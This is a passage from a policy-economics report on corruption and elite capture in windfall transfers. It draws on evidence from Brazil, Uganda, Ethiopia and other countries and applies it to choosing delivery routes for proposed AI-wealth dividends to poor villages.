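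Two other findings fit the model. Voters punished corruption less where transfers were larger, and extra money increased corruption more where the mayor's opponents were less educated.

This supports the Ethiopian and Indonesian evidence that leaders behave worse when they control more money. However, the audits show how often corruption occurred, not what share of the budget went missing, so they don't show whether d in the break-even rule rises. Larger budgets can also do some good. Brollo and colleagues cite a study by Stephan Litschig, who found that the same kind of transfer raised school spending and literacy in the 1980s.

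Evidence is mixed on whether windfalls change who runs for local office. Katovich found in *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery* that the announcement of an oil discovery alone drew less-educated people into local politics, while Monteiro and Ferraz found that royalties had little effect on who ran. If Katovich is right, a fund that announces large grants to local governments years in advance could attract less-educated candidates before it has paid anything.

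### Dividends in Alaska and among the Cherokee

Alaska pays some of its oil wealth directly to residents. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people were due to receive a $1,000 dividend and $200 in energy relief, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Each person applies to the state, which sends a cheque or pays into a bank account. Mayors don't choose the recipients or handle the money, so the problems in the Brazilian towns can't arise at the municipal level.

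State politicians hold the power instead, because the legislature sets the amount each year. In June 2026 Bill Walker, a former governor running for the office again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000. He argued that this would go a long way towards closing the state's budget deficit (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). The payment would equal a little over eight years of cheques at the 2026 level, and Alaskans would then have no further claim.

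The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, shares its casino revenue through a fund that pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year. According to Yelizarova, tribal law protects these dividends and the community governs the fund. Alaska's dividends are easier to cut because residents have no formal ownership of the money. The tribe keeps children's shares in a trust until they are adults, and often requires them to take a course in managing money before they are paid. This prevents parents from spending the shares, but the trust is another intermediary, and it could mismanage the money for 18 years before the child finds out.

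A tribal government can presumably amend its own laws, so legal protection doesn't remove politics altogether, but it does make a cut harder to hide in an annual budget. Both systems also depend on things that many poor villages lack, such as reliable identity records, bank accounts and courts that would hear a complaint.

### School grants in Uganda

The missing money in Brazil reminded Caselli and Michaels of an earlier discovery in Uganda, where the government sent district offices a grant for each primary school pupil to pay for things like textbooks. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed schools and compared what each school had received with what the government had sent. Between 1991 and 1995, the average school received only about 13% of its grant, and most schools received nothing. Schools in better-off communities received more. Like the households in the Indonesian rice programme,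 the schools were in effect bargaining with officials, and the poorest had the least power.

The government then began publishing the transfers to each district in newspapers, so that head teachers could find out what the district office had received. By 2001 schools were getting more than 80% of their money. Reinikka and Svensson credited the newspapers with much of the improvement, because schools closer to a newspaper outlet gained more.

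Paul Hubbard of the Center for Global Development disputed this in 2007. He pointed out that Uganda was reforming its public finances at the same time, that foreign donors had begun to watch school spending closely, and that the government had abolished most primary school fees in 1997, which made the grants much more important to schools.

National reforms should have helped schools near and far from a newspaper outlet alike, so comparing the two groups gives some evidence that the campaign worked. But a school near an outlet is usually also near a town, where officials might have carried out the other reforms sooner. The newspapers probably helped, but the whole improvement from 13% to 80% can't be attributed to the campaign. The randomized trial of rice cards in Indonesia is better evidence that information reduces theft, and it found a much smaller effect.

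### Money that leaves the country

Money can be stolen before it reaches a local intermediary. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, 2022) compares the dates of aid payments to 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid with the bank deposits that people and companies from those countries held abroad. In quarters when aid arrived, deposits rose in places known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland, but not in other financial centres.

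The increase in offshore deposits was equivalent to about 7.5% of the aid, and the share was higher in the countries that depended on aid most. The researchers couldn't see who owned the accounts, so some of the money might have been honest profits of companies with aid contracts, although those companies would have had less reason to choose only secretive places. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out stolen money that stayed in the country, such as money spent on a minister's new house.

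A 7.5% loss would reduce the poor's share of the money by the same proportion whichever local route a fund chose. In the first case of the break-even table, the local route would deliver about $0.54 per dollar instead of $0.582, and the direct route about $0.46 instead of $0.495, so the village committee would still be the better choice. But a fund that could pay households without going through the national government might avoid the loss, and a trial comparing two local routes would not reveal that loss.

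### Food aid in Ethiopia

In 2023 the US Agency for International Development and the United Nations' World Food Programme discovered that large amounts of food aid in Ethiopia were not reaching hungry people. They stopped deliveries to the northern region of Tigray in the spring and to the rest of the country in June. A memo by a group of donors described a coordinated scheme that involved federal and regional government bodies and benefited military units, among others. The Ethiopian government objected to the claim that it was mainly responsible.

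Platteau's solution to a dishonest leader depends on the donor's threat to stop paying. Donors carried out that threat in Ethiopia, where about 20 million people relied on food aid, and the people who suffered most were probably those whose aid had been stolen. Officials in Tigray blamed the suspension for hundreds of deaths from hunger. Before deliveries resumed later in the year, the agencies reduced officials' role in choosing recipients and handing out food.

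Audits in a single village would probably not have stopped the diversion, since local officials would have been taking part in a scheme their superiors supported. A fund that works in many places needs a way to quickly replace the people who deliver its money, so that it can stop a theft without stopping the payments.

### Fraud at GiveDirectly

GiveDirectly, the charity that paid households in the Bangladesh study, sends cash to recipients' phones partly to avoid intermediaries like these. In 2023 it disclosed that some of its own staff in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo had stolen about $900,000 intended for more than 1,700 families. Recipients normally register their own SIM cards to open mobile money accounts, but the charity had let its staff register the cards because travel in the region was difficult and dangerous. The staff could therefore control accounts in the recipients'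 names.

The money was a small share of what the charity sent worldwide, but the families who lost it had been promised an average of about $500 each, as much as a recipient in the $30,000 village. Even when payments bypass the chief, somebody still has to enrol people, issue phones or exchange electronic money for banknotes. These employees may be easier to dismiss than a chief, but villagers may know less about them and have no way to put pressure on them.

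### Whether benefits become votes or lasting power

The most detailed evidence on entrenchment comes from Brazil's oil towns. Inflation-adjusted royalty payments to towns rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008. Monteiro and Ferraz found that in the 2000 election, a town with royalties one standard deviation higher was 16 percentage points more likely to re-elect its mayor. This advantage disappeared in the 2004 and 2008 elections.

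The proposed explanation is that voters didn't know at first how much oil money the mayors had, so they took new hiring as a sign that a mayor was good at his job. As voters learned about the royalties and saw no improvement in services, they voted mayors out. Mayors also hired more people before the 2004 election, but it no longer helped them. In 2008, mayors found it harder to win in towns with local media.

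This is encouraging for a fund that publishes how much it sends, but voters may not always learn so quickly. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that oil royalties did help mayors win re-election where political institutions were weak. They argue that mayors in these places use the money for clientelism, trading favours for votes. The advantage could therefore persist in the worst-governed towns even after it had disappeared in the average one.

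Payments to poor households can also win votes. Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reviewed nearly 90 studies of social transfers. Their most consistent finding was that transfers increased support for politicians already in power, especially when the programme was well run (*Anti-poverty programmes can change how people see the state and each other*, 2026, in The Conversation). The abstract of their review, *The unintended consequences of social transfer programs*, describes the findings on political engagement, trust and social cohesion as mixed.

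Elections are supposed to reward good policies, so a government that gains votes by helping the poor has not necessarily captured the programme. It is different when a leader can remove a particular family from the list of recipients, as a village head might. Under Alaska's system, a politician can cut everyone's dividend but can't easily use it to punish one voter.

Most of this research concerns elected politicians, but the theory section's warning about leaders whom nobody can remove applies more to chiefs. Acemoglu and colleagues' study of Sierra Leone suggests that chiefs with few rivals kept villagers' loyalty through their control of land. New cash payments that required the chief's approval could plausibly work the same way, but the study did not cover cash.

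After the 2018 tax campaign in Kananga, chiefs chose the recipients of a government cash programme. In *Does Collecting Taxes Erode the Accountability of Informal Leaders?*, Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and colleagues (2024) used the campaign's lottery to compare chiefs who had collected the tax with those who hadn't. The tax collectors gave more of the benefits to poor households and were no more likely to keep benefits for themselves. Going from door to door may have taught them who was poor. These results offer some reassurance, but the chiefs had collected the tax for only one campaign, which is a short time in a job that people often hold for life.

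Kosec and Mo note that transfers don't always help the government, because people sometimes credit a charity or donor instead. They advise governments to make their own role clear, which builds trust in the state. A fund worried that village heads will take the credit might instead put its own name on every payment. This would probably work best if the fund also chose the recipients, because a family that got $500 after the head put it on the list would thank the head.

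## Paying out AI wealth: the proposals and the choice of route

Most plans for sharing AI wealth concern people in the United States, where the government can pay citizens without going through local leaders. The main exception is a proposed global dividend that would start in the world's poorest communities. Its supporters haven't yet explained who would enrol people there or deliver the money.

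### What the proposals specify

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth that AI produces. Futurism quotes the proposal as saying that the returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". According to The Decoder, OpenAI left policymakers and AI firms to work out how to pay for the fund. OpenAI calls its ideas exploratory. By June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants.

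A month later OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a stake in the company (5%, according to Tom's Hardware) and wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. The talks were at a very early stage, and the shares might go into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance has said that the president would rather give people shares than cash.

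Even money placed in an account in a child's own name may not reach the family. The government contributes $1,000 to the Trump Account of each child born between 2025 and 2028, and Michael Dell has funded 25 million accounts with $250 each. Families are enrolled automatically, but more than 90% of Dell's accounts were still unclaimed in late November (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Billionaire Michael Dell Urges US Parents to Claim $250 Trump Accounts*). SpaceX and its founder, Elon Musk, plan to give two SpaceX shares to every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*), so children whose parents never activate theirs will presumably miss out. Local intermediaries could help families sign up without choosing recipients or handling the money.

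Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a much larger public stake. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would hand over half of their stock to a national fund as a one-time tax. Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Each year the fund would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

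The official summary of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act gives no role to states, cities or community groups. But the Treasury could also spend the money on health care, education and housing, and local organizations would have to run the clinics and schools. Texas and New Mexico have used their own public wealth funds mainly to pay for education, according to Fortune (2026).

A national fund could also create a new elite at the top. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit a model's release. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplies,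 with no more than four from one party.

The evidence about chiefs and village heads is most relevant to the global dividend proposed by Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organisation that wants to share the gains from AI worldwide. Individuals would receive regular payments and hold a formal claim to them, but she doesn't say who would deliver the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, has been researching a fuller design for the trust, including its payouts.

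Economists have concentrated on questions other than the route the money would take. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposals by how much control citizens would have over the assets that produce the income. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI must become before the US government could use its share of the gains to fund a transfer worth 11% of the economy. If the government keeps capturing gains at the current rate, AI would need to be about five to seven times as productive as today's automation. Nayebi deliberately leaves open who would receive the transfer and how. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, lists which institutions should run such schemes among the questions it wants to help answer (*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*).

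Some money connected with AI already passes through local bodies. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, an average of about $195,000 each (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). The grants are unrestricted, so the organisations decide how to spend them. They provide services rather than cash, but the foundation relies on their judgement and honesty just as a fund would rely on a village committee's.

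### What people say they want

The most direct evidence on public opinion comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries that the Windfall Trust helped to run. In the survey, 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, while 9% preferred government grants or better public services. The most common worry was corruption in how the money is distributed (48.7%), followed by government interference (32.2%).

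But when the survey asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as health care and housing, and only 10% chose cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Consistent with this, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right.

The two questions may also have made people think of different providers. Someone could want a free clinic from her own government and still doubt that a global fund could run one. Either way, the published results cover trust in governments and companies but not in village heads, so the 67% figure is not evidence that people would reject a village committee.

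The respondents were also very different from the people a dividend would reach first. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Most were urban, and 67% were under 35. A farmer without a phone couldn't have taken part. The organisers describe the survey as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll.

In the online survey, 55% of respondents preferred to use a limited budget to give more to fewer people in genuine need. The leaders in Ethiopia and Malawi spread the benefits widely instead. The difference is understandable, because online respondents don't have to explain to a neighbour why she got nothing. A fund that wants narrow targeting shouldn't assume that villagers will want it too.

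### How AI money might differ from aid

A payment of $100 a year for each person in a village of 1,000 would total $100,000 a year, nearly 280 times the larger budget in the Ethiopian trial. Per person, it is about 20 times what GoBifo gave in an average year in Sierra Leone, but only about a twenty-seventh of the oil royalties that Presidente Kennedy received. The payment therefore falls between the amounts in the trials and those in the Brazilian research. Most of the evidence suggests that leaders behave worse as the money grows, but nobody has measured how much worse they would behave at this level.

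A dividend would also last much longer than the programmes in the trials. Researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, note that few cash programmes have expanded widely and lasted, particularly in low-income countries. A permanent payment avoids the problem of the last instalment but gives a leader more time to build a following.

People can sell a permanent claim. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova recounts that most people needed cash and didn't understand markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and ownership ended up with a small group of very rich men. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, which she attributes to a public education campaign and a more stable economy.

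The same thing could happen in a village. Suppose a trader offers a hungry family $200 for one member's right to $100 a year. He recovers his money in two years and collects $100 a year after that, and an audit of the fund's payments would find nothing wrong. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that such holdings should not be transferable, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Trammell and Ho mention limits on borrowing against future payments, like those that protect US social security. Both rules would be hard to enforce in a village, because a lender could keep the borrower's phone. In Andhra Pradesh, workers gave their account books to field assistants even without a loan.

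The value of AI companies could rise and fall sharply, and payments might follow it. Suppose the fund sends $100 a person one year and $70 the next because share prices have dropped. A village head who hands out only $50 in the second year can blame the stock market for the whole drop. Brollo and colleagues' model of Brazilian mayors predicts more theft when people can't easily connect what they receive with what was sent. A fund could hold back some money in good years to pay the same amount every year, and announce the amount by radio or text message.

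Villagers would not have paid taxes into the fund, so the leader couldn't make the poor pay for something that mainly benefits the rich, as can happen in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model of local taxation. But people may watch money less closely if they didn't earn it, and villagers have no vote over a fund based in another country. This makes it more important that they know exactly what they can claim and can complain to someone outside the village.

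### Paying everyone or only the poorest

If everyone receives the same amount, a leader can't reward his relatives with a place on a list of the poor, though he may still influence who counts as a resident. But most of the money then goes to people who need it less. Rich countries can recover some of it from the better-off through income tax, but Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken point out in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018) that this is difficult in poor countries, where most households pay no income tax.

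Hanna and Olken used data from Indonesia and Peru to compare paying everyone with using a proxy means test to target the same total budget at poor households. Targeting did substantially more good because poor households received much larger payments. But the test also left out some poor households while paying others that were no poorer.

The best choice also depends on the size of the budget. A family's first extra $100 may pay for food and medicine, while its fifth extra $100 pays for something less urgent. Adding up the value of each dollar under the assumption that Alatas and colleagues made, that it falls with the cube of consumption, gives:

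value of a payment = (x / 2) × [1 − (x / (x + t))²]

Here x is the person's yearly consumption without the payment, and t is the payment. The formula values each dollar relative to the first. For someone who consumes $300 a year, a $100 payment is worth about $66 and a $500 payment about $129, so paying five times as much does only about twice as much good.

Suppose the 200 people in the poorest fifth of the village each consume $300 a year. The fund can pay the same amount to all 1,000 villagers, or five times as much to each of 200 people on a list. The table shows what share of the list must be correct for the poorest fifth to do better than under equal payments. A random list would be about 20% correct. The calculation ignores costs and theft.

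| Budget per villager | Equal payment | Payment to each person on the list | Share of the list that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $50 | 24% |
| $30 | $30 | $150 | 31% |
| $100 | $100 | $500 | 51% |

In Bangladesh, the formula identified 52% of the poorest households, phone data 32% and community meetings 26%. If those figures applied to this village, all three methods would beat equal payments at $10 a person. At $100 a person, only the formula would beat them, and only narrowly. The case for choosing recipients would therefore weaken as AI dividends grew, even if the leaders choosing them remained honest.

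This calculation probably makes equal payments look too good in one respect, because it assumes that people spend the whole payment within the year. Someone who gets $500 might buy a cow or save some of it for a bad harvest, which makes the later dollars of the payment more valuable. But the calculation also undervalues equal payments by ignoring the benefit to the other 800 villagers, many of whom may be nearly as poor.

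### One village, three routes

Suppose the fund has settled on $100 a year for each villager and must decide how to send it. It could divide the money equally and pay it to phones or bank accounts. It could ask village leaders to choose the poorest fifth, who would share the whole $100,000. Or it could give the village a grant to spend on shared projects.

The table applies the break-even rule from the theory section to the three routes and to some variations on the second. As before, c stands for administration and d for diversion, but a is now the share of delivered money that goes to the poorest fifth.

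| Route | c | d | a | Poorest fifth receive per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments to phones or accounts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | $0.17 |
| Leaders choose and hand out cash, weak list | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.26 | $0.22 |
| Leaders choose and hand out cash, good list | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.50 | $0.41 |
| Leaders choose, fund pays directly, weak list | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.26 | $0.23 |
| Leaders choose, fund pays directly, good list | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.50 | $0.44 |
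| Village grant | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.20 | $0.14 |

All of these numbers are extrapolations, and some are rougher than others:

- **Administration:** The 10% for direct payments is the invented figure from the theory section. The 12% for leaders adds an invented 3% for running costs to roughly the 9% that Ethiopian leaders kept, from budgets of no more than $360. The 5% for the grant assumes that the $5,325 GoBifo spent on facilitation and management per village would be enough for a much larger sum.
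- **Diversion:** The 6% and 3% come from pensions in Andhra Pradesh, before and after the state introduced fingerprint cards. Those pensions were small, and recipients collected them in person. The 24% comes from Indonesian road projects.
- **Accuracy:** The 26% comes from the Bangladeshi community meetings, which allocated payments of only about $9. The 50% is a hopeful guess. It is slightly below the formula's result in Bangladesh, because Indonesian meetings came close to matching a formula.

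The rule compares amounts of money, so it favours a short list of large payments. With equal payments, each of the 200 poorest people gets about $87. With the weak list and leaders handing out the cash, 52 of them get about $414 each and the other 148 get nothing. The poorest fifth receive more money in total from the weak list, but by the formula for the value of a payment, they gain only about half as much as from equal payments. With the good list, they gain about the same as from equal payments.

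### Equal payments and who enrols people

Togo has already paid many people by phone without asking village heads to choose them. Its Novissi programme began during the pandemic and reached more than 920,000 informal workers, about a quarter of the country's adults, according to a concept note from Brookings (2023). Togo had no register of poor households, so the government used voter cards to identify people. It later used satellite images to find the poorest districts and phone records to find the poorest people in them. About 138,500 people received $10 million in total this way, about $72 each on average.

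Equal payments still require a list of who lives in the village. Local people are well placed to draw it up because they know who has died, moved away or had a baby. But a village head who compiles the list could add invented residents. If he added 50 and the fund paid $100 a year for each name, he would collect $5,000 a year without taking anything from real villagers, so they would have no strong reason to report him.

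The fund could instead fix the village's total at $100,000 and divide it by the number of names on the register. Fifty invented people would then cost every real person nearly $5 a year, and a family of five nearly $24. This would give villagers a reason to check a publicly posted list, but also a reason to exclude newcomers, as the farming community in Mexico excluded refugees. A villager left off the list would need a way to appeal to someone outside the village.

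Some people would also need another way to receive the money. If 4% of households had no phone, as in the Bangladesh survey, and all 40 people in them were among the poorest, a fifth of the people the fund most wanted to help would get nothing. A strict fingerprint check could exclude others, as identity requirements did in Jharkhand. The fund could pay these people in cash through an agent, who would be another intermediary but control only a small part of the money.

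The staff who enrol people need watching as closely as the village head. GiveDirectly lost money in Congo because its own employees had registered recipients' SIM cards. The fund could have one person enrol villagers and another visit a random sample of them later, without telling the enroller which households will be visited. Children's payments need a separate rule, because a parent will normally collect them. In a family of five with three children, that parent would control $400 of the $500.

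### Leaders' lists and the value of a place

If leaders choose the poorest fifth and hand out the money, a place on the list is worth about $414 a year per person, or over $2,000 for a family of five. That is more than a poor family of five consumes in this example ($1,500), and about 13 times the yearly benefit that families received in Indonesia's larger trial, where leaders' relatives had no advantage. Families would have much more reason to bribe, flatter or threaten the leaders than they did in any of the selection experiments, and those that got a place would have much more reason to vote for them.

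The leaders' allowance would also become very large. At the rate Ethiopian leaders kept, six leaders would share about $9,600 a year, or $1,600 each, more than five times what a poor villager in this example consumes. If the fund instead paid each leader a fixed $50 for a few days' work, the total would be $300, or 0.3% of the budget.

The fund could keep the benefit of local knowledge while giving leaders less power. It could fix the number of recipients, as the researchers did in Indonesia, and pay them directly. It could also draw up the first list with a formula, using a survey of all 200 households. At $4 a household, the survey would cost $800, less than 1% of one year's budget. Leaders and other residents would then check the list for people who had died, moved away or suffered a recent misfortune. Anyone who proposed a change would have to give a reason at a public meeting, and an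 outsider would hear complaints.

Leaders could still interfere after the payments arrive. Malawian chiefs told households to share their fertilizer vouchers, and a village head might likewise tell the 200 recipients to give part of their money to neighbours. This could make the outcome fairer if the recipient list was inaccurate. But it would also give the head control over money that the fund had paid directly to recipients to bypass him, and he could take some of it. The fund would need to interview recipients a few weeks after a payment to find out how much they had kept.

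Cash handling matters more than the table shows if diversion exceeds 6%. With the weak list, equal payments would deliver more money to the poorest fifth if leaders diverted more than about 24%. Leakage from Andhra Pradesh's work scheme was about 31% before the smartcards. Someone in the village could explain payment messages to recipients who can't read, but the fund doesn't need that person to carry the cash.

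### The village grant

Of the three routes, only a grant could provide the public services that most people in the survey wanted for their communities. A clinic also can't be divided up the way the table implies. The $0.14 assumes that the poorest fifth get a fifth of the benefit and that a dollar spent on a project is worth a dollar in cash. For a grant to match equal payments, each dollar properly spent would have to be worth about $1.20 to the poorest fifth.

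A good project could easily meet that standard. A village well can save every family hours of walking, and no family could afford to dig it alone. Eleven years after the GoBifo programme began, its villages still had one more type of working facility than others. But every year this village would receive more than 20 times what GoBifo gave a typical village over three and a half years. After it had built a well, a school and a clinic, it might run out of good projects. The leaders might then hire people, as the Brazilian mayors did, and some of those hired would probably be the leaders' relatives.

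The choice of project and the handling of money need different safeguards. A secret ballot would make it harder for the village head to choose the project, as it did for elites in Afghanistan. The fund could offer cash for every household as an option, so that villagers wouldn't have to approve a weak project just to use the grant. Residents could report broken water pumps and absent nurses, which they will notice before any inspector does.

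Checking building materials is a job for professional auditors. If an audit cost the same as those in Indonesia, it would take less than 0.4% of this grant. If the certainty of an audit kept the missing share to 19%, as it did there, the poorest fifth would receive about $0.15 per dollar. That is still slightly less than they would receive from equal payments, unless the projects were worth more than they cost.

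The fund would have to announce who was responsible for the money before any of it arrived, to avoid the kind of confusion that led to embezzlement of food aid in Afghanistan. A permanent grant would make that position valuable for decades, so the fund could also limit how long anyone holds it.
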